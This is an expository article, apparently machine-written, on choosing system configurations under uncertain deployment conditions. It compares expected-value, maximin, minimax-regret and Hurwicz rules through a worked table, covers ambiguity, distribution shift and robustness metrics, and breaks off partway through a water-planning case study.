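# Choosing between worst-case and average-case performance when the deployment distribution is uncertain

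## Choosing before the conditions of use are known

Decision theory studies how people and organisations choose, and how they should choose, when the result depends partly on facts they do not control. A common case is choosing a system's settings before it goes into use. A hospital installs a diagnostic model trained on last decade's patients. A database administrator allocates memory for queries that customers have not yet sent. An AI company sets the score at which a safety filter blocks a request. Each has to guess what the conditions of use will be, and may guess wrong.

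Here, the operator is whoever makes the choice, and a configuration is anything the operator fixes before use, such as a parameter setting, a trained model, a threshold or a whole decision policy. The operator can aim for the best average result over the conditions it considers likely. It can also guard against the worst conditions it considers possible. These aims often favour different configurations, and statisticians, economists, control engineers and machine-learning researchers have all had to decide how to weigh them.

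### The decision as a table

Decision theorists usually write such a problem down as a table. *Decision Theory* (Bradley, 2014) uses the example of a traveller with an appointment who must choose between walking and taking a bus before she knows how heavy the traffic is. Walking gets her there a little late whatever the traffic. The bus gets her there early if traffic is light and very late if it is heavy. In the table, the rows are her options, the columns are the possible states of the world (light traffic, heavy traffic), and each cell holds the consequence of one option in one state.

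For an operator, the rows are configurations, the columns are conditions of use, and the cells hold performance figures. Suppose a system that carries out tasks has three possible configurations. The operator estimates a 0.7 probability that conditions will be as expected, 0.2 that they will be somewhat shifted, and 0.1 that they will be adverse. The middle columns of the table give the number of tasks completed per 100.

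| Configuration | Expected conditions (0.7) | Shifted conditions (0.2) | Adverse conditions (0.1) | Expected performance | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 70 | 20 | 79 | 20 |
| B | 55 | 50 | 45 | 53 | 45 |
| C | 80 | 60 | 35 | 71.5 | 35 |

The word "expected" does two jobs in that table. Expected conditions are simply the ones the operator thinks most likely. Expected performance is an average over all three columns, with each column weighted by its probability:

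- A: 0.7 × 90 + 0.2 × 70 + 0.1 × 20 = 63 + 14 + 2 = 79
- B: 0.7 × 55 + 0.2 × 50 + 0.1 × 45 = 38.5 + 10 + 4.5 = 53
- C: 0.7 × 80 + 0.2 × 60 + 0.1 × 35 = 56 + 12 + 3.5 = 71.5

Each configuration's worst case is the smallest figure in its row, which for all three is in the adverse column. Ranking by expected performance puts A first, C second and B last, and ranking by worst case reverses that order. If one configuration had the highest figure in every column, it would rank first either way, but A leads in the first two columns and B in the third.

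A third way to score the cells is by regret, which is how far a configuration falls short of the best one available under the same conditions. Under adverse conditions, B completes 45 tasks and A completes 20, so A's regret is 25 tasks.

Each column of the table represents a stream of easy and hard tasks, and each cell is an average over that stream. "Worst case" therefore means the worst of the three streams, not the single hardest task that could arrive. All three configurations might well fail on that task, and comparing them on it would then give the operator no reason to prefer any of them.

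The table also assumes that the states are causally and probabilistically independent of the option chosen. The textbook chapter *Decision Problems* explains that the statistician Leonard Savage, whose work gave these tables their standard form, required this independence. One traveller boarding a bus does not make traffic heavier, but the choice of threshold for a safety filter may change the conditions in which it operates. If a lenient threshold attracts people who want to abuse the system, adverse conditions are more likely under the lenient configuration than under the strict one, and the same probabilities no longer apply to every row.

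Someone also has to decide which conditions get a column in the table. *Decision Problems* treats this as a trade-off between quality and effort, since omitting a relevant condition makes the decision worse, but trying to list every possible condition uses up the time available to decide. The chapter proposes checking whether the choice is sensitive to the feature in question. For example, the chance of rain affects whether to take an umbrella, but the chance of a dust storm on Mars does not. For an operator who cares about worst cases, omitting a relevant condition is the more dangerous error, because B's worst case is 45 only if there is no overlooked fourth condition in which B does worse.

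### The nominal distribution and departures from it

The probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 make up the operator's nominal distribution, its best single estimate of the conditions of use. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, call this the reference distribution and note that it is typically the empirical distribution of historical data, in which each condition's probability is its share of past records.

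A cruder method is to replace the uncertain quantity with its mean and plan for that. Kuhn and colleagues repeat an old warning against this "flaw of averages". A server with just enough capacity for the average load is overloaded whenever the load rises above the average, so its performance at average load is a poor guide to its average performance. Weighting every condition by its probability avoids this mistake, but the probabilities are themselves estimates. An operator who picks the configuration with the highest expected performance from a long list will tend to get one that is good but also happens to benefit from errors in those estimates. Decision analysts call this effect the optimizer's curse, and machine learning researchers call it overfitting.

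The estimate can also be wrong about future data even if it accurately describes past data. Distribution shift is a difference between the distribution used to build or test a system and the one the system encounters in use. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025), a paper on medical prediction, observes that predictive performance often degrades at deployment and attributes this to a drift in the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes. This drift can take several forms, which harm performance in different ways.

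Sometimes the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes while P(Y|X), the probability of each outcome for a given input, stays the same. This is called covariate shift. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model that learned from daytime images and then has to work at night, when contrast and brightness are different. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (2026) describes a model trained on younger patients and then used on an older population. What that model learned about the relation between inputs and outcomes may still be true, but it had few older patients to learn from, and its errors on them counted for little in training but count for a lot now.

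The mix of groups can also change, even if the system serves each group as well as before. Suppose a system correctly handles 95% of requests from one group of users and 55% from another. If the first group sends 80% of the traffic, the overall figure is 87%. If the groups send equal shares, it falls to 75%. When the groups are the categories a model has to predict, such as sick and healthy, researchers call this change label shift. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of large general-purpose models, defines it as a change in the frequency of the labels while the distribution of features within each label stays the same. An overall score can hide such changes. *dashi* (2026), which describes a software library for characterising dataset shift, warns that using a model on data from a new source can alter both the reliability of its predictions and their calibration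 (how well the stated probabilities match the actual frequencies), and recommends that operators monitor each source separately.

Concept shift, a change in the relation between input and outcome, P(Y|X), is harder to deal with. A hospital may revise its treatment protocol, so that patients with the same features fare differently. Or it may adopt new criteria for diagnosing sepsis, an example from *dashi*, so that the label "sepsis" no longer applies to the same patients. More data from before either change would not help the model, because the old records now contain wrong answers, and more such records would only make the model more confident in those answers.

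According to *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, most shifts in healthcare change both the inputs and the relation between inputs and outcomes, and a remedy designed for only one of these changes cannot handle both. An operator who labels a column "shifted conditions" is therefore often grouping several changes that it could not have forecast individually.

### Risk and ambiguity

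How far the operator should trust the figures 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 depends on where they came from. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) drew the classic distinction between risk and uncertainty. He used "risk" when the distribution of outcomes over a group of similar instances is known, by calculation or from past statistics, and "uncertainty" when a case is so unusual that nobody can form such a group. Bradley notes that authors draw the lines in different places, and uses "ambiguity" when a decision maker is partly ignorant of the relevant probabilities. In what follows, an operator faces risk if it knows the probabilities and ambiguity if it does not.

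Knight thought that the distinction between risk and uncertainty made no practical difference in a single isolated case, because people turn their opinion into a ratio and treat it like any other probability. The best-known evidence against him is a thought experiment that Ellsberg put to a number of economists and statisticians and reported in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961). One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls. Another holds 100 red and black balls in an undisclosed proportion. A correct bet on the colour of a drawn ball wins $100. Most people do not care which colour they bet on, but whichever colour it is, they would rather draw from the urn whose proportion they know.

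No assignment of probabilities fits both preferences. If red is more likely from the known urn than from the unknown one, black must be less likely from the known urn, because the two probabilities add up to one in each urn. People who prefer the known urn both times are therefore responding to something besides the probability of winning. Ellsberg called this the ambiguity of their information, which he said depends on the information's amount, type, reliability and "unanimity".

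Ellsberg gathered his evidence informally, under what he described as nonexperimental conditions, and some eminent people he asked, including Paul Samuelson, did not show this aversion to ambiguity. Later work has made the tendency hard to doubt, and Kuhn and colleagues cite studies that found it in financial markets, insurance and individual decisions. But these findings do not show that people ought to avoid ambiguity. A follower of Savage would reply that the probabilities should already reflect any doubts about the evidence, and that the decision maker should then act on those probabilities. Ellsberg answered that someone who has used all the available evidence to reach an estimate can still ask how far to trust it. He also reported that a number of sophisticated people wanted to keep their choices even after seeing that those choices conflicted with Savage's axioms.

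Two operators using the table above could both put the probability of adverse conditions at 0.1. One has ten years of logs in which adverse conditions consistently occurred in a tenth of the weeks. The other asked three engineers, got three very different answers, and chose 0.1 because it needed a figure. Both compute 79 for A, but the second operator has much less reason to rely on that number, and the calculation doesn't reflect this difference.

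More data does not always solve this problem. When Ellsberg imagined letting people first draw a small sample of one red ball and one black ball from the unknown urn, their reluctance fell only somewhat. He also pointed out that ambiguity can be high even when there is plenty of information, if the information conflicts or may not be relevant. Ten years of logs from customers who have since left would be an example.

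Ambiguity is seldom total. In one of Ellsberg's examples, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. The chance of drawing red is exactly one third, while the chance of drawing black could be anywhere from zero to two thirds. Someone facing this urn can rule out many distributions but can't tell which of the rest is correct. An operator with similarly partial knowledge can define the set of distributions that remain possible, called the ambiguity set, and assess how each configuration would perform across it.

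### Why the choice cannot always wait

Operators often cannot wait to learn the conditions of use before choosing the option that performs best under them. Kuhn and colleagues describe most practical decision problems as depending on quantities that are either measured with error or revealed only after the decision maker has committed. Waiting may also be self-defeating, because the operator has to let customers use a system to find out how they will use it.

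Designers can partly avoid the problem by choosing now and adjusting later. Some methods let a model correct itself during use. Others adapt it beforehand with unlabelled data from the place where it will run, but there may be no such data before launch. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* points out that retraining consumes power, memory and time that might not be available once the system is running. An operator can usually move a threshold in minutes, but replacing a trained model, or the hardware a database runs on, can take weeks and may mean testing everything again.

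The operator also has to notice that conditions have changed, and the original configuration stays in place until the switch is finished. If switching from A to B took a month, an operator that had chosen A would complete 20 of every 100 tasks for at least a month after conditions turned adverse. If detection and switching were instant and free, the operator could run A and change to B only when conditions turned adverse, so A's poor performance in those conditions would hardly matter. The initial choice therefore matters more when switching is slower or more expensive.

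## Three rules: expected performance, worst case and regret

An operator that must choose a configuration in advance needs to reduce each row of the table to a single score. Here u(x, s) is the performance of configuration x under conditions s, and p(s) is the probability of those conditions. In the running example, u(x, s) is the number of tasks completed per 100.

The expected-value rule scores a configuration by its average:

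maximise over x: Σₛ p(s) · u(x, s)

In the running example it picks A, with 79 tasks.

Abraham Wald, the founder of statistical decision theory, used a rule that needs no probabilities. Maximin scores each configuration by its lowest figure:

maximise over x: minₛ u(x, s)

It picks B, whose worst case is 45 tasks.

In 1951 Savage proposed applying the same caution to regret. His rule, minimax regret, scores x by its largest regret in any column, where y stands for any available configuration:

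minimise over x: maxₛ [ max_y u(y, s) − u(x, s) ]

The best figures in the three columns are 90, 70 and 45, which gives these regrets:

| Configuration | Expected conditions | Shifted conditions | Adverse conditions | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| B | 35 | 20 | 0 | 35 |
| C | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Minimax regret picks C, which is never more than 10 tasks behind the best configuration in any column, though it is not the best in any of them. Lecture slides from TU Delft (2010) recommend the rule to elected politicians, who may have to justify a decision after the outcome is known.

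The regret rule can rank configurations differently from expected performance only because it uses the maximum regret. Averaged with the operator's probabilities, the regrets are 2.5 for A, 28.5 for B and 10 for C. A beats C by 7.5 tasks, the same margin as in expected performance (79 against 71.5). Regret is measured from the best figure in each column, which is the same for every configuration, so ranking by average regret gives the same order as ranking by expected performance.

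Leonid Hurwicz, an economist who later shared a Nobel prize for his work on mechanism design, thought of a compromise between optimism and pessimism. He set it out in a series of short notes in 1951, as *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) recounts. The operator picks a coefficient of optimism α between 0 and 1 and weights the best and worst figures in each row:

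maximise over x: α · maxₛ u(x, s) + (1 − α) · minₛ u(x, s)

A scores 20 + 70α, B scores 45 + 10α and C scores 35 + 45α. B scores highest when α is below about 0.29, C from there up to 0.6, and A above 0.6. At α = 0 the rule is maximin. All of these rules choose the configuration with the best score, whereas satisficing accepts any configuration that reaches a preset target.

### Averages and the probabilities behind them

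Savage published the best-known argument for averaging in 1954, three years after proposing minimax regret. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, he proved that anyone whose choices meet certain conditions chooses as if they had given every state a probability and every consequence a number (its utility), and then taken the option with the highest average utility. Machina and Siniscalchi (2013), in *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*, describe this as a joint axiomatisation because the theorem derives both the probabilities and the utilities.

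One of the conditions is that the person can rank all the options consistently. Another important condition is the sure-thing principle: if two options have the same consequences in some state, that state should not affect the choice between them. For example, if two thresholds for a safety filter give identical results at weekends, the weekend results are no reason to prefer either threshold, however good or bad those results are.

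Many people violate the sure-thing principle when betting on a draw from Ellsberg's urn, even though the principle sounds hard to deny. The urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. These people would rather bet on red than on black. But if yellow also wins in both bets, they prefer black-or-yellow (60 balls for certain) to red-or-yellow (anywhere from 30 to 90). A yellow ball pays the same in both bets of each pair, so by the sure-thing principle, making yellow a winning color should not change their preference.

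An average can account for disasters if the scores include the extra harm they cause, so fear of disasters is a weaker reason to reject averaging than it looks. Suppose that completing fewer than 30 tasks breaches a contract, and the penalty is as bad as losing another 100 tasks. The adverse figure for A is then effectively −80 instead of 20, its average falls from 79 to 69, and the expected-value rule favors C at 71.5. Utilities can reflect how bad an outcome is in this way, but not doubt about the probabilities.

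Such doubt is often reasonable. Gilboa and Marinacci entered the details of two imaginary patients, John and Lisa, into five heart-disease risk calculators from American medical institutions. John's estimated risk was 25%, 27%, 25%, 53% and 50%, and Lisa's was 11%, 21%, 11%, 27% and 27%. The calculators disagreed even though heart disease has many independent cases and good statistics, and most operators have much less evidence than that.

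A wrong prior does harm only if it changes the choice. In the running example, A has the highest expected performance whenever the probability of adverse conditions is below 0.4, no matter how the remaining probability is divided between the other columns. An operator whose estimates range from 0.05 to 0.3 can therefore install A without resolving the disagreement. If the estimates range from 0.1 to 0.6, somebody has to pick a number before the expected-value rule can give an answer.

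Savage's theorem doesn't help with choosing the probabilities. Sinn (1980) complained that the theory requires people to have subjective probabilities but doesn't specify which ones. He argued that under complete ignorance it is wise to give each of n states the probability 1/n, a rule that goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. In the running example, the expected number of tasks under Laplace's rule is 60 for A, about 58.3 for C and 50 for B.

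But the answer depends on how the operator has drawn the columns. Suppose it splits "adverse conditions" into "adverse on weekdays" and "adverse at weekends", with the same figures in both. Each of the four columns now has a probability of one quarter, and the averages become 50 for A, 48.75 for B and 52.5 for C. The choice has moved from A to C, although the operator has learned nothing. A defender of Laplace could require that the columns be comparable in some natural way, but an operator who can tell which columns are comparable is not completely ignorant.

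### What maximin guarantees

Maximin avoids the problem by giving a guarantee that holds whatever the probabilities are. If the table is right, B completes at least 45 tasks. This guarantee is most useful when somebody is trying to bring about the worst conditions. An opponent who can see the configuration will look for the conditions in which it performs worst, so past frequencies are a poor guide to future ones.

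Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler (1989) gave a milder version of the rule a foundation like Savage's. They weakened his requirement of independence and added a taste for hedging. Someone with that taste, who is indifferent between betting on red and betting on black from Ellsberg's unknown urn, would be at least as happy to toss a coin between the two bets, because the coin makes the chance of winning exactly one half whatever the urn contains. Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that a person who meets their conditions acts as if she had a set P of priors and judged every option by its lowest expected value over that set:

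maximise over x: min over p in P of Σₛ p(s) · u(x, s)

Suppose the operator thinks the probability of adverse conditions is between 0.1 and 0.5, and that conditions will otherwise be as expected. The lowest expected performance over this range is 55 for A, 50 for B and 57.5 for C, so the rule picks C. The rule reduces to expected value if the set of priors P contains only one prior, and to Wald's maximin, which picks B, if P contains every possible prior. The theorem doesn't determine the size of P, so the operator has to choose it.

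In its pure form, maximin can give up a large gain in one state for a small gain in another. *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent* (Puppe and Schlag, 2006) compares an option that yields 0 in one state and 20 in another with an option that yields 1 and 10. Maximin selects the second option, giving up 10 units in the good state to gain 1 in the bad one. In the running example, every figure in the adverse column is lower than every figure in the other columns, so maximin's choice depends only on the adverse column. It would still select B if B completed only 46 tasks under expected conditions.

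Another oddity appears if the operator hires a contractor who completes 30 extra tasks in adverse conditions, whichever configuration is running. The adverse figures rise to 50 for A, 75 for B and 65 for C. The lowest figures are now 50 for A, 50 for B (in shifted conditions) and 60 for C, so maximin switches from B to C. Expected value and minimax regret keep their original choices, because adding 30 tasks to every configuration leaves the differences between them unchanged in every column.

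Whether this is a fault depends on what the operator cares about. If the operator needs roughly 45 tasks to stay in business, the contractor has removed the danger that B protected against, and dropping B makes sense. If every task is worth the same, there seems to be little reason for the contractor to affect the choice.

The most damaging objection to maximin is that it can ignore evidence. Savage raised a version of this objection in 1951. Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye (2026), in *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification*, prove a general form for a policy maker who decides what share of a population should get a new policy, using estimates of its effects with normally distributed errors. If the new policy is no better than the status quo in at least one possible state, and welfare under the status quo can be as low in such states as in any other, then keeping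 the status quo whatever the data is a maximin rule.

The proof rests on the states in which the status quo is at least as good as the new policy. No rule can do better in those states than keep the status quo, so no rule can have a better worst case than the lowest welfare the status quo produces there. Always keeping the status quo has exactly that worst case.

Suppose the status quo is certain to be worth 0, the effect of the new policy could be anything from −10 to 10, and a huge pilot study estimates it at 8. Normally distributed errors have no limit, so even a harmful policy has a minute chance of producing an estimate that high. A rule that adopts the policy after such a result has slightly negative expected welfare if the policy is harmful, while never adopting it always yields 0. Under maximin, the best choice is therefore, strangely, never to adopt the policy, however large the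 pilot is.

In other problems, every rule is maximin, so the criterion can't help choose between them. Montiel Olea and colleagues note that this is typically the case when both the new policy and the status quo could be arbitrarily bad. Guggenberger and Huang (2024), in *On the numerical approximation of minimax regret rules via fictitious play*, give this as a reason to consider other criteria.

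A defender of maximin can reply that the operator should first use the data to discard states that are no longer credible, then apply maximin to the rest. After a huge pilot that found an effect of 8, few people would still find −10 credible. This is a good reply, and in effect it replaces Wald's rule with Gilboa and Schmeidler's. But the operator then needs a separate principle for deciding when a state is no longer credible.

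Minimax regret usually responds to data without such help, because it counts missed opportunities as well as harm. In the pilot example, never adopting the policy has a maximum regret of 10, reached when the effect is 10. Adopting it only when a precise estimate is positive has a much smaller maximum regret, because serious mistakes are very unlikely. Montiel Olea and colleagues mention a debate over whether minimax regret can lead to the same extreme pessimism, but they think the problem is more pressing for maximin in realistic cases.

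Yata (2021), in *Optimal Decision Rules Under Partial Identification*, applied minimax regret to a school-building programme in Burkina Faso. The education ministry had scored 293 villages and built schools in the 132 that ranked highest. Yata asked whether it should also build in the top 20% of the remaining villages. The data showed the effect only near the cutoff, so he assumed a limit on how fast enrolment could change with a village's score. For a plausible range of limits, expansion would not be cost-effective under the rule, so the choice was to keep the status quo. This result depended on enrolment data and estimated costs, and different data could have reversed it.

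### The least favourable prior

Minimax rules take no probabilities as input, but a person who follows one often chooses as if she had assigned some. Statisticians find these implicit probabilities by treating the decision as a game against nature. The operator picks a configuration, and an imaginary opponent picks the probabilities for the columns that make the operator's best achievable score as poor as possible. These probabilities are called the least favourable prior.

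In the running example, the least favourable prior for maximin puts all its weight on adverse conditions. The operator can then get at most 45 tasks, and any weight on the other columns would raise that maximum. An operator who installs B on maximin grounds is therefore choosing as if adverse conditions were certain.

For minimax regret the answer is less extreme. Let q be the probability of adverse conditions and give the rest to expected conditions. The expected performance is then:

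- A: 90 − 70q
- B: 55 − 10q
- C: 80 − 45q

C overtakes A in expected performance at q = 0.4, and B overtakes C at q = 25/35, or about 0.71. Between these values C has the highest expected performance and therefore the lowest expected regret, which is 10 because C's regret is 10 in every column. Every other choice has an expected regret of at least 10 in this range, so its worst-case regret is also at least 10, which makes C the minimax regret choice. Every q from 0.4 to 0.71 is a least favourable prior, because the operator can limit expected regret to 10 at any q by choosing C.

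An operator can use this to check the rule against its own beliefs. If it has estimated the probability of adverse conditions at 0.1 from good logs, choosing C means acting as if that probability were at least four times as high, and losing an average of 7.5 tasks per 100. If the 0.1 was a guess and 0.5 would not be absurd, C is much easier to defend.

Larger problems are too big to solve by reading a table, but the answer can be computed by playing the same game repeatedly. Guggenberger and Huang use a method from the 1950s called fictitious play, in which the two players take turns and each responds to the record of the other's past moves. In the running example, if the operator starts with A, nature responds with adverse conditions, where A has its largest regret, and the operator answers with B. Nature's best response to an equal record of A and B is expected conditions. Its own record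 is now half adverse and half expected, so q is 0.5, and the operator's best response is C. As play continues, the largest regret from the operator's accumulated mix of choices approaches the minimax value of 10.

Guggenberger and Huang tested the method on a choice between two treatments with 300 observations on each. Even after they used the problem's symmetry to shorten the list, there were about 10^13,637 deterministic rules for turning the data into a choice. After 51 minutes on a desktop computer, their algorithm produced a rule whose maximum regret was 0.006939, compared with a theoretical value of 0.006940. The algorithm does not have to check every rule, because the policy maker's best response to a given prior is an ordinary expected-value calculation. Finding nature's best response is harder, and the work grows exponentially with the number of unknown quantities that nature controls.

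### Options that nobody chooses

In 1954 the statistician Herman Chernoff objected that minimax regret depends on the menu. Suppose an engineer proposes configuration D, which somebody has built purely for adverse conditions. It completes 5 tasks in expected conditions, 10 in shifted conditions and 100 in adverse ones. The best adverse figure is now 100 instead of 45, and the regrets change:

| Configuration | Expected conditions | Shifted conditions | Adverse conditions | Largest regret |
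|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| B | 35 | 20 | 55 | 55 |
| C | 10 | 10 | 65 | 65 |
| D | 85 | 60 | 0 | 85 |

Minimax regret now picks B. Adding D has reversed the order of B and C, even though D has the largest regret and the operator rejects it. This doesn't happen with expected value or maximin, because they score each row independently of the others.

Defenders of minimax regret point out that a new option doesn't change the ranking of the others unless it is the only best option in some state, a condition Puppe and Schlag formulate. If D completed 40 tasks in adverse conditions instead of 100, every existing regret would stay the same and C would remain the choice. With D at 100, the operator learns that 45 tasks was not the limit in those conditions, and an operator who cares about missed opportunities has reason to take that into account. Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for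 minimax regret choice correspondences*, goes further and treats failures of independence from irrelevant alternatives as the behavioural sign that a person perceives ambiguity.

That reply works if the operator could actually install D. If D is only hypothetical, the 100 is a poor standard for judging the others. So whoever uses the rule has to establish which configurations are available before computing regrets, and should be suspicious if a colleague who favours B proposes a long list of extra options.

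### Which axioms lead to which rule

The objections so far have a common form: each describes a harmless-looking change to the table that reverses somebody's choice. The mathematician John Milnor turned such complaints into a system in *Games Against Nature* (1951), a RAND memorandum that he published in revised form in 1954. He wrote down conditions that a rule for choosing without probabilities ought to meet and worked out which rules meet them. The conditions that separate the rules are these:

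| Condition | Laplace | Maximin | Hurwicz | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding an option does not reorder the others | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Splitting a column into identical copies changes nothing | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Adding the same amount to every figure in a column changes nothing | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| A mix of two equally good options is at least as good as either | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

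Hurwicz's rule is flawed because it can score a mix of two configurations below either one alone. Suppose one configuration completes 100, 0 and 0 tasks in three conditions, and another completes 0, 100 and 0. Each scores 100α, since its best result is 100 and its worst is 0. If the operator sends half its tasks to each, the results become 50, 50 and 0, so hedging lowers the score to 50α for any α above zero.

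Milnor's argument for maximin, as Puppe and Schlag outline it, applies the conditions one after another. If the column labels carry no information and extra options cannot reorder the existing ones, only the figures in a row matter, not which columns they are in. If duplicate columns also change nothing, how often a figure occurs doesn't matter either. Adding the requirement that an option which is better in every column must rank higher leaves only the highest and lowest figures. Hurwicz's rule is still possible at this point. The condition on mixing then eliminates the highest figure, which leaves maximin.

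Minimax regret follows from a similar list of conditions, with two changes. First, the condition on new options applies only to those that are not uniquely best anywhere. Second, a stronger independence condition ensures that risks the operator cannot influence do not affect its choice, which is why the contractor made no difference to minimax regret.

Puppe and Schlag found a gap in these derivations, which require the same range of payoffs to be possible in every state. In practice this may be false. For example, a firm may do worse in any recession than in any boom. If no configuration could complete more than 45 tasks in adverse conditions, or fewer than 50 in the other two, Milnor's conditions no longer lead only to maximin. They are equally compatible with ignoring the adverse column and applying maximin to the others. Puppe and Schlag recover the original result by assuming some overlap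 between the ranges and adding one more condition.

Nordbrock (1974), in *A Rational Decision Criterion, the Iterated Minimax Regret Criterion*, lists eight desirable properties of a decision rule and notes that none of the usual rules has them all. His iterated form of minimax regret has all eight, but only for decision problems that meet extra conditions.

All the rules in the table, though, share the condition that the column labels carry no information, and for most operators this is the condition to examine most closely. It expresses complete ignorance, which Arrow and Hurwicz (2011) set out to characterise in *An optimality criterion for decision-making under ignorance*. An operator with even rough evidence that adverse conditions are rare has a reason to treat the columns differently, and Milnor's results do not require it to discard that evidence. Savage's axioms and those of Gilboa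 and Schmeidler both allow the operator to use it.

### Splitting a population between options

So far the operator has installed one configuration everywhere. Often it could split its tasks between two, as a government can give a new policy to part of a population. Minimax regret then tends strongly toward a split.

Suppose a policy's effect could be anywhere from −10 to 30 per person and no available data can narrow the range. Treating everyone risks a regret of 10, and treating nobody risks a regret of 30. If a share d of the population gets the policy, the regret is 10d at the bottom of the range and 30(1 − d) at the top. Both equal 7.5 when d = 0.75. In general, when the range includes zero, the share that minimizes the maximum regret is the upper limit divided by the width of the range.

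Splitting tasks between configurations also changes whether D is used. With only A, B and C available, splitting does not help, because every mix has a largest expected regret of at least 10. Once D is available, an operator that sends about 61% of its tasks to C and 39% to D has a largest expected regret of about 39.5, well below the 55 for B. D is therefore used, and the objection that an unwanted option reversed the choice applies only to an operator that must pick a single configuration.

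When there is some data, the case for splitting depends on how much uncertainty remains. Montiel Olea and colleagues consider a policy maker who has results from other countries and assumes a limit on how much the effect can differ between similar countries. If the effect in her own country can differ from that in the most similar country by at most about 1.25 standard errors of that country's estimate, the minimax regret rule never splits. Above that threshold, no rule that compares a weighted sum of the estimates with a cutoff is optimal, and infinitely many rules that sometimes split are optimal.

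These rules can lead to different decisions. In an example that Montiel Olea and colleagues calibrated to an earlier empirical study, an estimate of 20 from the most similar country leads one optimal rule to treat everyone and another to treat about 92% of the population. They suggest using the optimal rule that splits the population least often, since many governments are reluctant to apply a policy to only part of a population.

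Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu (2023), in *Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret*, argue for splitting even when the data do measure the right effect. Suppose a treatment either succeeds (+1) or fails (−1), doing nothing is worth 0, and a trial records 100 successes and 99 failures. The usual rule treats everyone, but it would treat no one if one success had been a failure. Kitagawa, Lee and Qiu attribute this instability to judging rules by their mean regret over possible samples, and propose using mean squared regret instead. This equals the square of the mean regret plus the variance of the regret, so it penalises rules that are usually right but sometimes badly wrong.

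Squaring regret favours intermediate shares. Suppose the effect is either +1, with probability π, or −1. If a share d gets the treatment, the expected regret is π(1 − d) + (1 − π)d. This is linear in d, so the best share is 0 or 1 unless π = ½, when all shares do equally well. The expected squared regret is π(1 − d)² + (1 − π)d², which is lowest at d = π, so the planner should treat a share equal to the probability that the treatment works. In the trial with 100 successes, the minimax version of the rule treats 54% of the population, and that share falls to 46% if one outcome switches.

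This stability comes with higher regret on average. In another of their examples, the true effect is 1 and the planner sees a single observation with a standard deviation of 1. The all-or-nothing rule makes the largest possible mistake, a regret of 1, about 16% of the time. The split rule has a regret above 0.95 only 1.4% of the time, but its mean regret is 0.208 instead of 0.159 because it nearly always leaves some people without a treatment that works. A planner who repeats such decisions many times might reasonably prefer the lower mean, while one who decides once for a whole country has more reason to accept the higher mean to make a large mistake less likely.

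Splitting also treats similar people differently, which Montiel Olea and colleagues mention as a fairness concern. The calculations assume that what happens to one part of the population does not affect the other. This is plausible for many medical treatments, but much less so for a safety filter that applies a strict threshold to some users and a lenient one to others, because people who want to abuse the system would try to join the lenient group.

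## What "robust" can mean

An operator can correctly call B the robust choice because it has the best worst case, or C because it has the smallest maximum regret. Engineers, planners and machine-learning researchers have measured robustness in many ways, and these measures can rank the same options differently.

People who plan water supplies and flood defences have studied this problem closely, because reservoirs and dikes last for decades and nobody can forecast the climate, population and economy over that time. They call uncertainty "deep" when the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, how the system works, how much each outcome matters or how outside conditions will change. Planners can then list plausible futures, or scenarios (the columns in the operator's table), but cannot rank them by likelihood.

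### From a row of figures to one score

*Robustness Metrics* (McPhail et al., 2018) shows that eleven common measures of robustness all use the same three steps to turn a row of the table into a score.

The analyst first decides whether to keep the performance figures as they are or transform each one into a regret or a pass or fail against a threshold. Then she selects the worst scenario, the best, the one at some percentile, or all of them. McPhail and colleagues treat this step as setting how risk-averse a measure is, since a measure that uses only extreme scenarios leads to more cautious choices. Finally, if she selected more than one scenario, she summarises the figures with a mean, a sum, a variance or some other description of the distribution's shape.

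Here are seven of the measures, with the configuration that each would select in the running example.

| Measure | Figure in each cell | Conditions used | Summary | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Tasks completed | Worst | None needed | B |
| Maximax | Tasks completed | Best | None needed | A |
| Laplace's rule | Tasks completed | All | Mean | A |
| Minimax regret | Regret | Worst | None needed | C |
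| Mean-variance | Tasks completed | All | Mean and spread | B |
| Undesirable deviations | Shortfall from the configuration's own median | Worse half | Sum | B |
| Domain criterion, pass mark 40 | Pass or fail | All | Share of passes | B |

A milder form of minimax regret uses the 90th percentile of regret instead of the maximum. This makes little sense with three scenarios, but with 125 it means the dozen or so with the highest regret don't affect the choice.

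B scores better on undesirable deviations because in adverse conditions it falls only 5 tasks below its median of 50, while A falls 50 below its median of 70. The measure doesn't depend on how high the median is, so a configuration can score well by being mediocre in all conditions.

Mean-variance includes the level of performance, but it has a similar weakness. One version divides the mean plus one by the standard deviation plus one, which gives about 2.0 for A, 3.1 for C and 10.0 for B. A configuration that completed exactly 10 tasks in every condition would have no spread, so it would score 11 and rank above B, even though B completes at least 45 tasks in every condition. The standard deviation also penalises unexpectedly good results as heavily as bad ones.

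McPhail and colleagues expect two measures to agree more often when one option always outperforms the other. Measures of level, such as maximin and Laplace's rule, must then agree. But a measure that includes spread can still rank the worse option first, as the 10-task configuration shows.

### How often the measures agree

To see how much this matters in practice, McPhail and colleagues applied ten of the measures to three planning problems. They left out the domain criterion, so the tests included no pass/fail measure.

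One problem was the water supply of southern Adelaide, Australia. The options were 72 plans for building desalination plants, stormwater schemes and household rainwater tanks at various dates, and the scenarios were 125 projections of future rainfall. A plan's performance was the share of years in which supply would meet demand.

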